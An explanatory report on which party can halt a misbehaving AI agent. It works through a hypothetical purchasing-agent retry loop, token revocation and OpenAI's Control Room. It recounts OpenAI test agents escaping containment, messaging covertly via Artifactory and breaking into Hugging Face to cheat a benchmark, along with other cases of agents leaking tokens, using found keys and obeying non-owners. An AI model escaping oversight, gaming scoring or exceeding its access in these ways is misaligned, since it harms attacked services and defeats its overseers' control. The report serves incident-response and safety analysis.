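# Who must contain an AI agent incident: model provider, agent platform, deployer or affected service

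## Who are the parties, and what does containing an agent incident involve?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions through tools such as web browsers, code and other companies' online services. Businesses and individuals use agents to write software, answer customers, manage mailboxes and buy goods. Agents can also cause damage by deleting files, leaking data or flooding another company's systems with requests. Containing an incident means stopping further harm and limiting its spread, as distinct from repairing the damage or finding its cause.

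Someone who notices a problem with ordinary software on their own computer can usually close the program. An agent, however, often depends on several companies. One trains the model, another runs the software around it, and a third deploys the agent, which may harm a fourth that has no contract with the companies behind the technology. The company able to stop the agent may have no duty to do so and may not know that anything is wrong.

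### A hypothetical example: the purchasing agent

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to restock its shops. The agent runs on a software company's platform, which uses another company's language model, and orders goods through a supplier's online system. An employee tells the agent to order forty cases of paper towels.

The platform's software sends the model the instruction and a description of the tools the agent may use. The model returns a text request to call the ordering tool with a certain product, quantity and delivery address. The software reads the request, attaches a credential the supplier issued to the retailer (a password, key or token that lets an agent act in a system), and sends the order. The supplier's system records the order and replies with a confirmation.

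But the supplier has recently changed the format of its confirmations, and the platform's software cannot read the new one. The software reports a failure to the model, which requests the order again, and this loop produces ten duplicate orders a minute. After an hour the supplier has about 600 orders, each of which looks genuine on its own, for a total of some 24,000 cases.

Conventional software carries out the actions that an agent's model requests. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law has arranged for dangerous machines to be stopped, Perez explains that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and the program that holds the account sends it. Ordinary measures, such as cancelling a credential or cutting a connection, can therefore halt an agent whatever its model produces.

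### The roles, and who fills them

The model provider is the company that trains the model and usually runs it, on its own or rented servers. The agent platform is the software company, which runs the agent's program, connects it to tools and often stores its credentials. The deployer is the retailer, because it puts the agent to work under its own authority, and the user is the employee who typed the instruction. The affected service is the supplier, the outside party in whose systems the agent acts and does harm.

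One firm may fill several of these roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, contrasts OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with HubSpot's Breeze Agent. OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it, and can see the setting where the agent works. HubSpot controls the orchestration and some of the inputs, but may leave the agent's design and configuration to its customers and see only part of what happens next. A complaint about ChatGPT Agent can therefore go directly to OpenAI, while a complaint about a Breeze agent may have to pass through two or three companies before reaching one that can act on it.

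A model provider also counts as the deployer when it tests its own system before release, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts 1,901 AI incidents by the companies involved. By that rule, OpenAI was both provider and deployer in July 2026, when agents in one of its internal tests reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The user's role is the most loosely defined of the five, since a person may be able to instruct an agent without having the right to. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat channels and the power to run commands on their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers tried to break them over two weeks. The paper distinguishes the owner, who configures an agent and can withdraw its permissions, from non-owners, who can only talk to it. The agents tended to satisfy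 whoever wrote to them most urgently or most recently, and one wrecked its owner's email set-up at a non-owner's request. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that owners install themselves, so there may be no separate platform company to contact when something goes wrong.

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" in narrower senses. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who has an agent do the household shopping is therefore not a deployer under the Act, although that person puts the agent to work just as the retailer does. If the platform sells the purchasing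 agent under its own name, the parties fall under these definitions as follows.

| Party in the example | Position under the AI Act's definitions |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Agent platform | Provider of an AI system, and a "downstream provider" because it builds a model into that system |
| Retailer | Deployer |
| Employee | No separate position; works under the retailer's authority |
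| Supplier | None |

These positions can shift. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) traces how a company may pass from one legal role to another, mainly under Article 25, which it interprets as intended to make accountability follow control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful about how far the Act achieves this. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model depends on the model's supplier for knowledge of its limits, and software companies have in some settings pushed risk management onto end-users who had little practical control. The empty row in the table reflects a different gap. The Act's term "operator" covers six kinds of business, from product manufacturers to importers, but not the owner of a system that an agent happens to act upon.

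### Containment in the response cycle

Security teams had procedures for stopping damage long before AI agents existed. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides incident handling into detection, response and recovery. Response includes containment, which keeps the incident from spreading, and eradication, which removes whatever would let it continue or return, such as malware, a compromised account or an unfixed vulnerability. Recovery restores normal operation.

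In the paper towel incident, containment means keeping new duplicate orders out of the supplier's system and stopping those already inside from going further. The platform eradicates the cause by repairing the software that misreads confirmations. During recovery, people cancel orders, issue credits and put goods back on shelves. Containing the incident doesn't require understanding its cause. Nelson and colleagues allow for emergency workarounds that last only hours, so the supplier could block the retailer's account at once and look for the reason afterwards, though this would also stop the retailer's genuine orders.

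It is debatable whether the flood is a security incident. The US statutory definition that Nelson and colleagues quote requires a threat to information or systems "without lawful authority", or a breach of law, security rules or acceptable-use policies. The purchasing agent holds a valid credential, and nobody has broken in. If the supplier's terms limit repeated orders, it could point to a breach of them. Otherwise, it would have to argue about what the credential authorised. The classification matters because a company may not start its response plan, which provides on-call staff and the power to disconnect systems, until somebody declares an incident.

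*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes three other ways agents strain the cycle. Whether an action is harmful often depends on intent and context. For example, an order for forty cases may be correct the first time and wrong the second. Agents also keep producing new plans, which bring new kinds of failure. Finally, their actions have side effects that build up across steps and tools. Within an hour of the second order, the supplier's warehouse may have loaded lorries, and its stock system may have reordered from the factory. Halting the agent then would not recall the lorries or cancel the factory order.

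An agent may also have left something running. Shapira and colleagues watched agents turn short conversational requests into permanent background processes with no end condition, report success and move on. If the purchasing agent had written a small script to retry its first failed order every six seconds, the orders would keep coming even after the model provider cut off the model. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators must close things in the right order. On this view, a clean stop has to deal with each scheduled task the halted agent leaves behind and each instruction it has already sent.

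Xiao and colleagues propose having the agent do much of this work itself. Their system checks for trouble after each tool call, using rules that people or a language model wrote in advance. When a rule matches, the agent uses its own tools to contain and repair the harm, then ends the task. In tests on agents that write code, operate computers and control simulated or physical devices, the system detected more than 90 per cent of incidents, and more than 95 per cent of attempted repairs succeeded. This could be the quickest remedy for a retry loop that someone foresaw, provided the supplier's system lets the agent cancel orders. It is less useful for an agent that works around its limits. Perez argues that stopping an agent must depend on controls it cannot alter or circumvent, and a procedure that the agent carries out on itself does not meet that condition.

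### Five questions that have different answers

In an AI agent incident, we need to ask separately who knows of the harm, who is able to halt the agent, who is entitled to, who is obliged to, and who pays. An escalator emergency is simpler because anyone who sees the danger can press a nearby stop button without permission.

The supplier will probably notice the duplicates first. It sees a busy customer account, but nothing that shows an agent placed the orders or which platform or model was behind it. The companies that could trace the orders may see nothing unusual, since the loop reaches the model provider as a small number of similar requests among a great many. Hugging Face was in the supplier's position in July. It detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days later. Nelson and colleagues advise every organisation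 to keep a channel open for outsiders who report that one of its systems is attacking theirs, but this helps only victims who know which organisation to contact.

The model provider, the platform, the retailer and the supplier can each cut off some part of the activity, but whether they are entitled to do so depends on contracts and law. The platform's engineers may be able to stop the retailer's agent with one command and still have no right to interrupt a customer's purchasing. Nelson and colleagues want contracts with service providers to settle this beforehand, including whether a provider may decide on its own to shut down a service to contain an incident. A right to halt an agent is also of little use if the agent cannot identify who holds it. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger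 who had changed a display name to match the owner's.

Perez offers some evidence that lacking the means to stop an AI system and lacking the authority to stop it are separate problems. Two language models from different laboratories coded some 1,400 recorded AI incidents, and in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 that Perez kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, informational, economic and societal harms mostly involved a legal or institutional gap, in which someone could have intervened but nobody had clear authority to. Cases involving physical harms or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. The coding covers AI of every kind and depends on the judgement of two models, so it cannot establish how often agents in particular go unstopped. It does suggest that a new legal power to intervene would help only in some cases.

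A party can be able and entitled to act and still not do so. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, a man was trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. Riders walked past him, though any of them could have pressed the stop button, and he died ten days later. Without a duty that gives one identifiable party the task, the supplier, the platform and the model provider could each watch the orders mount and assume that the retailer will deal with them.

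Whoever later pays for the harm may have no access to the agent. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) observes that the law assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user. It removes a defense but does not by itself establish which of the three should have stopped the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, notes that cyber insurers already send lawyers and public relations consultants to a client after a breach, but that neither can intervene in a running agent. It expects insurers to need in-house or contracted technical teams that can.

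### Shared responsibility and the party outside the contract

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* is a well-known way of dividing such tasks in cloud computing. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is responsible for the layers it operates, from the physical security of its buildings up to the host operating system and the software that divides one machine among many customers. The customer is responsible for what it installs on top, including its own operating system and security patches, its applications and its firewall settings. AWS calls its own share security "of" the cloud and the customer's share security "in" the cloud. The boundary depends on the service the customer chooses, and the customer may hand part of its share to a partner firm. Each side secures what it controls, and a contract records the boundary. Several AI frameworks have since borrowed this idea.

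Agreements of this kind also cover the purchasing agent, one between the retailer and the platform and another between the platform and the model provider. The supplier is party to neither, and its only contract, with the retailer, is for the sale of goods. It cannot look up which company agreed to watch for runaway loops, and if both agreements leave the task to the other side, it has no standing under either to object. Nelson and colleagues describe incident teams at partner organisations as usually "peers without authority over each other", and the supplier is not even a partner of the platform.

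Advice on incident response also focuses on what providers and deployers can do to contain an agent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that AI providers may need to revoke access or restrict what an agent can do, and that deployers may need to disable applications. For organisations targeted by AI-enabled attacks, it suggests guidance on detection, attribution and working with police and regulators, but no steps to stop an attack. The one measure the supplier can take on its own is to refuse the retailer's orders. This protects its warehouse but leaves the agent running, and an agent instructed to buy paper towels may try the next supplier on its list.

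## Who can halt a running agent, and what does each halt leave undone?

The purchasing agent depends on software and equipment in several places, and someone could interrupt it at any of them. Perez lists six such places and finds that a halt at any one of them is only partial. The table applies the list to the paper towel orders. Perez assigns control of the tool connections to the deployer, but in this example the platform also controls them because it stores the retailer's credential.

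| Halting point | Who controls it | What a halt achieves | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | The agent gets no new instructions | The platform's software may still carry out instructions it already has |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Retailer and platform | The agent loses one route to the supplier | The program may retry, or find another tool or route |
| The program's server | Platform, retailer or cloud operator | The loop ends on that machine | The program can start again elsewhere |
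| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests there | The program keeps running, with orders already on their way |
| The compute hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Nobody can run a model on the withheld processors | Processors already sold keep working |
| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Every machine on that supply stops | The supplier's warehouse goes on packing |

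One company usually controls both the model and the servers it runs on, but halting each affects different customers. A provider can refuse to produce output for a single account while its servers keep working for everyone else, whereas shutting down the servers interrupts every customer who relies on them. Neither measure stops the platform's software from sending a request it has already received, such as one for forty cases that arrived a second before the halt.

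Killing the agent's program stops its loop, but unless the engineer also turns off automatic restarts, the program may be running again within seconds with its unfinished task intact. Hosting systems often restart a program that stops unexpectedly, because their operators normally want the service back.

Few hardware controls can be used in an emergency today. Export controls govern who may acquire advanced chips, but not what owners do with them afterwards. Perez describes proposals for processors that would work only while they held a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Such a processor would stop if its key were not renewed, so nobody would have to find the agent and send it a command. Someone would still have to decide when to refuse renewal, and on what evidence. Refusal would also stop the processor's other work.

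Cutting the electricity has the same drawback, and it may corrupt the logs that investigators need to work out what the agent did.

Perez notes that the list is not exhaustive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated with each other through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that channel would have been another way to interrupt them as a group.

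None of these halts reverses what the agent has already done, as with the loaded lorries. Perez calls this "the blind spot of stop". The list of controllers also omits the affected service, here the supplier, which runs the system at the other end of the tool connection and can refuse any request that arrives there.

### How delegated access works, and who can withdraw it

The agent can place orders because the retailer has given it limited access to its account with the supplier. Many online services arrange this through OAuth, a standard that lets an account holder grant a program such access without sharing a password. A manager at the retailer clicks "connect" on the platform's website, which opens the supplier's login page. The manager signs in and approves a list of permissions, such as placing orders but not changing bank details. The supplier then issues the platform a token, a string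 of characters that represents this approval. The platform attaches this credential to every order, and the model never needs to see it.

The supplier can cancel the token in its own system at any time. The retailer can usually withdraw its approval without the platform's help, on the page of its supplier account that lists connected programs. The platform can ask the supplier to cancel the token, or it can delete its own copy, which is less effective because any other copy still works. The model provider can't do any of this because it neither issued the token nor holds it.

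Stopping an agent does not disable a token it has leaked, so someone also has to cancel the token at the service that accepts it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model, while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, published a researcher's token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in a public repository. Strangers could then copy the token and use it even after the model was stopped, unless someone cancelled it at GitHub.

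How quickly a cancellation takes effect depends on how the service checks its tokens. Some services look up each token in a central record, so a cancelled token fails on its next use. Others check only the token's digital signature and expiry time, which is faster and puts less load on the central record. But they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires, so services often issue an access token that lasts for minutes or an hour, along with a longer-lived refresh token that the program exchanges for new access tokens. Once the refresh token is cancelled, the program can't use it to get new access tokens.

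Suppose the supplier's ordering system checks only a token's signature and expiry time, and the supplier cancels the agent's access 22 minutes into the incident. If the agent received a one-hour access token at the start, it keeps placing orders until minute 60, for a total of 600. If access tokens last five minutes, the last one expires by minute 27 and the total is at most 270. But short lifetimes require every connected program to keep requesting new tokens, so a fault in the system that issues them will soon stop all the programs, including those working properly.

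Cancelling a token also does not block access the agent obtains in some other way. When the connection fails, the platform may ask the retailer's employee to reconnect. If the employee approves the permissions again, the supplier issues a new token and the duplicate orders resume. An agent may also find credentials that nobody gave it. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used developer keys they found online to access US Census Bureau data, TechSpot reported. Those keys would still have worked if OpenAI had cancelled every credential it had issued to the agents.

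### What the supplier can do alone

The supplier's strongest measure is to block the retailer's account. This stops orders placed with any token, including a new one that an employee approves by mistake, but it also stops orders from the retailer's human buyers. Cancelling the agent's token lets the buyers keep ordering, if the agent has a token of its own. If the retailer has given the platform its buyers' password, the supplier cannot block the agent without also blocking the buyers.

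As a compromise, the supplier could limit the account to one order a minute and reject the rest. Most human buyers could carry on, and the supplier would have time to make enquiries before taking a harsher step against a good customer. The loop would continue, though, because the agent's software treats each rejection as another failure and the model tries again. The supplier's computers would still have to receive and refuse nine requests a minute.

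The supplier could instead reject any order that matches one from the past hour in product, quantity and address. This would stop nearly all of the duplicates, but it would also block an order from a shop manager who needs another forty cases, and it would miss an agent that changed the quantity to forty-one after several refusals.

The supplier can target all of these measures more easily if it can tell agents from people. Perez cites *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes separate channels for agents that a service could close while leaving its human channels open. The supplier could then protect its warehouse without cutting off its customer's buyers. A shop that recognises a particular company's agent can also block it entirely. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that Amazon had blocked Meta's shopping agent and planned to block Google's and OpenAI's too.

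### The paper towel orders, minute by minute

The agent places ten duplicate orders a minute, and the supplier notices after 20 minutes, after receiving 200. If the supplier's staff can block the credential themselves within two minutes, another 20 orders arrive, bringing the total to 220 orders, or 8,800 cases of paper towels.

Suppose instead that the person who notices cannot block anything and has to telephone. Reaching somebody at the retailer who understands the problem takes 30 minutes, and the retailer takes another 30 to reach the platform. The platform stops the program at minute 80. By then the supplier has 800 orders for 32,000 cases, and 580 of those orders arrived only because the supplier had to rely on other companies. A limit of one order a minute, imposed at minute 22 and kept during the calls, would have held the total to 278 orders.

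These totals assume that every order goes straight from the agent's program to the supplier. Many systems place a queue between the two to avoid losing messages when the receiver is busy or broken. If the platform's queue is a separate service and holds 50 orders when the halt occurs, it will still deliver all 50 after the model or the agent's program stops. Blocking the credential stops these orders, because the supplier checks it as each order arrives.

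If the 50 orders were waiting inside the supplier's own system, past its credential check, the supplier would also have to put a hold on accepted orders. The team that manages access may not run the warehouse software. In the table, the queue is at the platform except in the second row. The last row assumes that the platform needs a further 30 minutes to reach the model provider.

| Halt | Minute | Orders received by then | Queued orders that still go through | Total |
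|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier blocks the credential | 22 | 220 | 0 | 220 |
| Supplier blocks the credential, but the queue is beyond its credential check | 22 | 220 | 50 | 270 |
| Retailer withdraws its approval in its supplier account | 50 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Platform stops the program and empties the queue | 80 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Platform stops the program only | 80 | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Model provider stops the model | 110 | 1,100 | 50 | 1,150 |

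The retailer can save at least 300 orders if it withdraws the agent's access itself instead of calling the platform. Somebody there has to know that the page of connected programs exists and have permission to use it, and that person may well not be the employee who instructed the agent.

The model provider comes last in this example because it is furthest from the party that noticed the problem. That sequence could easily be reversed if the agent were sending small batches of orders to hundreds of suppliers. Each supplier might see nothing odd and could protect only itself, so one halt at the platform or the model would prevent more harm than any single supplier could.

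### Halting one session, one customer or a whole model

The narrowest halt ends a single session, meaning one run of the agent on one task. The platform can end the paper towel session while the retailer's other agents keep answering customers and checking invoices. But the fault remains, so the next employee who asks for paper towels may start the loop again. The halt may also fall between two steps that belong together. If the agent has placed an order but not yet entered it in the retailer's stock records, a buyer who sees no towels on the way may order more.

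Suspending the retailer's account prevents new sessions from repeating the fault. It also stops every other agent the retailer runs on the platform, perhaps including one that orders fresh food for the next morning. The retailer could lose more from empty shelves than from several hundred surplus cases of paper towels, most of which the supplier would take back.

A model provider may find it hard to be even this selective. The platform often sends all of its customers' requests to the model under its own account, so the provider may have no label that separates the retailer's requests from the others. Without one, the provider can only switch off the whole platform, with all of its customers. Platforms could avoid this by attaching to each request a customer reference that need not reveal the customer's name.

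Halting a whole model affects everyone who uses it. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide because it could not sort their users by nationality. Hospitals, banks and other retailers may rely on a halted model in their daily work, and they would get no more warning than the retailer with the faulty agent. That disruption would be far out of proportion to 24,000 cases of paper towels. Halting the model makes more sense when the fault lies in the model itself and appears wherever people use it, or when nobody can yet tell which sessions are dangerous.

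The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, lists several measures between these extremes, including slowing a system down, cutting off one account and suspending an identified pattern of use. Perez also describes a partial halt in August, when the company developing Astra could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company, OpenAI, paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, moved the model into isolated test environments and continued to develop it.

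A narrow halt disrupts fewer people, but the party applying it has to know more. The platform must find the right session among thousands before ending it. The supplier knows only which customer account the orders came from, so it can quickly halt that account but nothing narrower. In a fast-moving incident, it may be reasonable to apply a wide halt first and narrow it as information arrives, if whoever applied it is also ready to lift it. Perez found no legal instrument that settles who may authorise a return to service.

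### Why a provider cannot cut off a downloaded model

Everything so far assumes that the model provider runs the model. Some companies instead publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model. The user's requests never pass through the provider's servers, so the provider has no account to suspend or output to withhold, and may not know that the copy exists.

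The provider cannot build a remote switch into the weights file because weights are data and do nothing until other software loads them. The provider could publish software that requires permission before running the model, but a user could alter that software or load the weights with a different program.

If the retailer ran its purchasing agent on a downloaded model, the retailer or the cloud company renting it the machine would control the model and its servers. The provider could remove the file from its website, withdraw the retailer's licence or release a corrected version, but none of these steps would stop an existing copy. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of the model versions they controlled. Perez also notes that none of the forty legal and industry instruments in the study's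 survey is addressed to the websites that distribute models, though removing a file there would only prevent new downloads.

An individual could run both a downloaded model and an open-source agent program, such as OpenClaw, on a computer at home. No model provider or platform could then intervene. The owner could switch the computer off, and the internet or electricity company could cut the connection. Otherwise, each affected service would have to defend itself separately. Processors that need a renewed licence to keep working might one day provide another way to halt the agent, but only on computers that have them.

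One advantage of local control in an emergency is that the retailer has less reason to hesitate, because switching off its own machine doesn't cut off any other company's model.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers research work, such as training runs, evaluations and data processing. OpenAI gives the same 35-second figure in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November 2026 account of how it handles models from training to release.

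*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the system stops a job. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training and either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software uses a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until the service returns.

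At ten orders a minute, an agent would place about six orders in 35 seconds. A halt this fast would make little difference in the paper towel case, where noticing the problem took 20 minutes and the telephone calls took an hour. The retailer's agent would be outside the system in any case. The 35-second figure also does not apply to OpenAI's public services. According to 凤凰网's report of the company's announcement, those services run on a more centralised design and have their own procedures for withdrawing a model and responding to emergencies.

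Even within OpenAI's research, Control Room acts only on the model's output. A command the agent has already issued can still finish running, as can a program it left on another machine, and a token it has published remains usable. Control Room also cannot act on other companies' models.

The time a halt takes is counted only from when a person or a monitor decides to intervene, and much can go wrong around that decision, as an incident on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, shows. TechSpot reported that a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for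 another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The purchasing agent would have placed 1,500 more orders in those two and a half hours.

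## Who stopped OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face?

Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents from its systems on 13 July 2026. OpenAI began to stop the test that had produced them six days later, and the two companies realised the next day that they were dealing with the same incident.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents exchanged messages and reached the open internet by exploiting flaws in software they shared. They then broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them cheat.

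### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before the attack. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that in late May an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The board was inside Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own machines to supply agents with software packages. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

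Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. The next day, responders discovered that an intruder had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The team in May and the responders on 27 June had both seen it. The people handling the outage repaired the software and closed the route they knew of, and the company then ran more agents on the same test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. The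 new agents had as much reason as the earlier ones to look for a way round, and they found another route.

OpenAI could have ended these runs at any time without asking anyone outside the company. On 27 June, the people looking at the alert decided it didn't warrant stopping them.

### How Hugging Face contained the intrusion

The agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Over the weekend, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. Hugging Face detected them through a monitoring system that uses a language model to pick out real threats from everyday noise. It closed the flaws that had let them in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that serious alerts will now reach a member of staff within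 minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the company's response.

The notice says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The date of 13 July comes from Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes at length. The last action recorded in the reconstruction took place at 14:14 UTC that Monday. The reconstruction starts on 9 July, two days before the break-in, because it includes the agents' preparations on another company's servers. Hugging Face estimates that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its own infrastructure, which fits OpenAI's dates.

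Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions and described the attacker as a single autonomous agent. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, unpaid, with access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, so the company's report remains the main evidence of how it responded.

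The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face ended it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article on an Italian website, counts 7,677 of the 17,600 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Allowing for the shorter last day, the rate fell from about 320 actions an hour to about 80. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack slowed because, by the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator they identified, and the agents had found little that would help them fool the test's scoring. Neither reason involved anyone at OpenAI deciding to intervene. Hugging Face still had to remove the remaining agents, which were copying its private source code in the early hours of 13 July.

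A few agents tried to stop the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces messages from agents that refused to take part, and mentions that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. None of them alerted a human, according to a letter to OpenAI from Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress. Their refusals made little difference because hundreds of other agents carried on.

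Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It could not notify the agents' operator because it did not know which model the agents used, or whether the model ran on a provider's servers or was an open-weight copy. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines.

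### How the two companies made the connection

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact before either knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. After reading the public notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's technical report dates it to 17 July, "the next day" after the notice. The report is later and more detailed, so 17 July is more likely.

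At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time about the company's own network, which agents were also attacking. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets from a store of OpenAI's credentials, including some that belonged to the security tool. Some of that day's agents used a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They regained administrator access to Artifactory with key material that earlier agents had left there, so ending the earlier runs had not removed the danger.

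The connection came to light on 20 July, when responders found credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. (Willison writes that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials, but gives no number.) Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face, and announced it publicly on 21 July.

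OpenAI learned of its role while trying to warn Hugging Face that it might be a victim, four days after Hugging Face had publicly described the attack. The two companies identified the source by comparing the evidence each had. An identifier on the agents' requests might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner.

This case was easier in one respect because OpenAI was the model provider, the agent platform and the deployer. It could end a run without anyone else's help or permission, and Hugging Face had only one company to deal with once it knew the source. The incident therefore shows how the agents' operator and the service they harmed dealt with each other, but not how a separate provider, platform and deployer would. If three companies had filled those roles, OpenAI's discovery on 20 July might only have started an argument about which of them should act.

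### How long OpenAI took to halt everything

OpenAI had full control of the agents but still took ten days to finish stopping them. The introduction to its technical report dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but the report's table of events shows that responders began stopping runs on the evening of 19 July. Early on 20 July, they disabled 311 Artifactory folders that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day, they blocked ExploitGym from running.

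By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the family of models behind the attack had been shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, along with models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been missed because it handled little traffic. A company that runs many experiments at once may have to search its own systems to find out what is still running.

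### The other companies involved

The agents reached Hugging Face through several other companies' services, often using credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI identifies one of these companies only as "Organization 1".

| Party | Its part in the incident | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Its Artifactory software contained flaws the agents exploited | 6 July for the first flaw; later flaws undated |
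| Hugging Face | The agents broke into its production systems and used its users' credentials | 20 July |
| Modal, a cloud company, and one of its customers | The agents took over the customer's application and attacked Hugging Face from it | No date in OpenAI's report |
| Organization 1 and one of its users | The agents stored stolen credentials and attack files in the user's account | No date in OpenAI's report |

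JFrog heard first because OpenAI had found a flaw in its product, and software companies have long had procedures for handling such flaws. Modal's customer was in a more awkward position because the agents had used its application as a base for attacking Hugging Face, which might have mistaken the customer for the attacker. Modal confirmed that its platform had not been compromised, although the customer's application had been. Hugging Face recovered the logs for its reconstruction from that application during what it calls its "counter-intervention" to stop the intrusion, so its response reached a system that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI.

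The attack may have involved more services than OpenAI's report names. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm caused by AI, the agents created nearly one million shortened web links for the attack. Outside researchers published this finding on 25 September, and OpenAI replied that it was consistent with activity the company was already investigating.

### OpenAI's wider review

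When OpenAI reviewed its logs, it found that agents had interfered with other organisations too. A Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, cites a person briefed on the review who put the total at roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. The number was still rising, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. Some incidents were little more than spam on websites. OpenAI still regards the Hugging Face break-in as the most serious.

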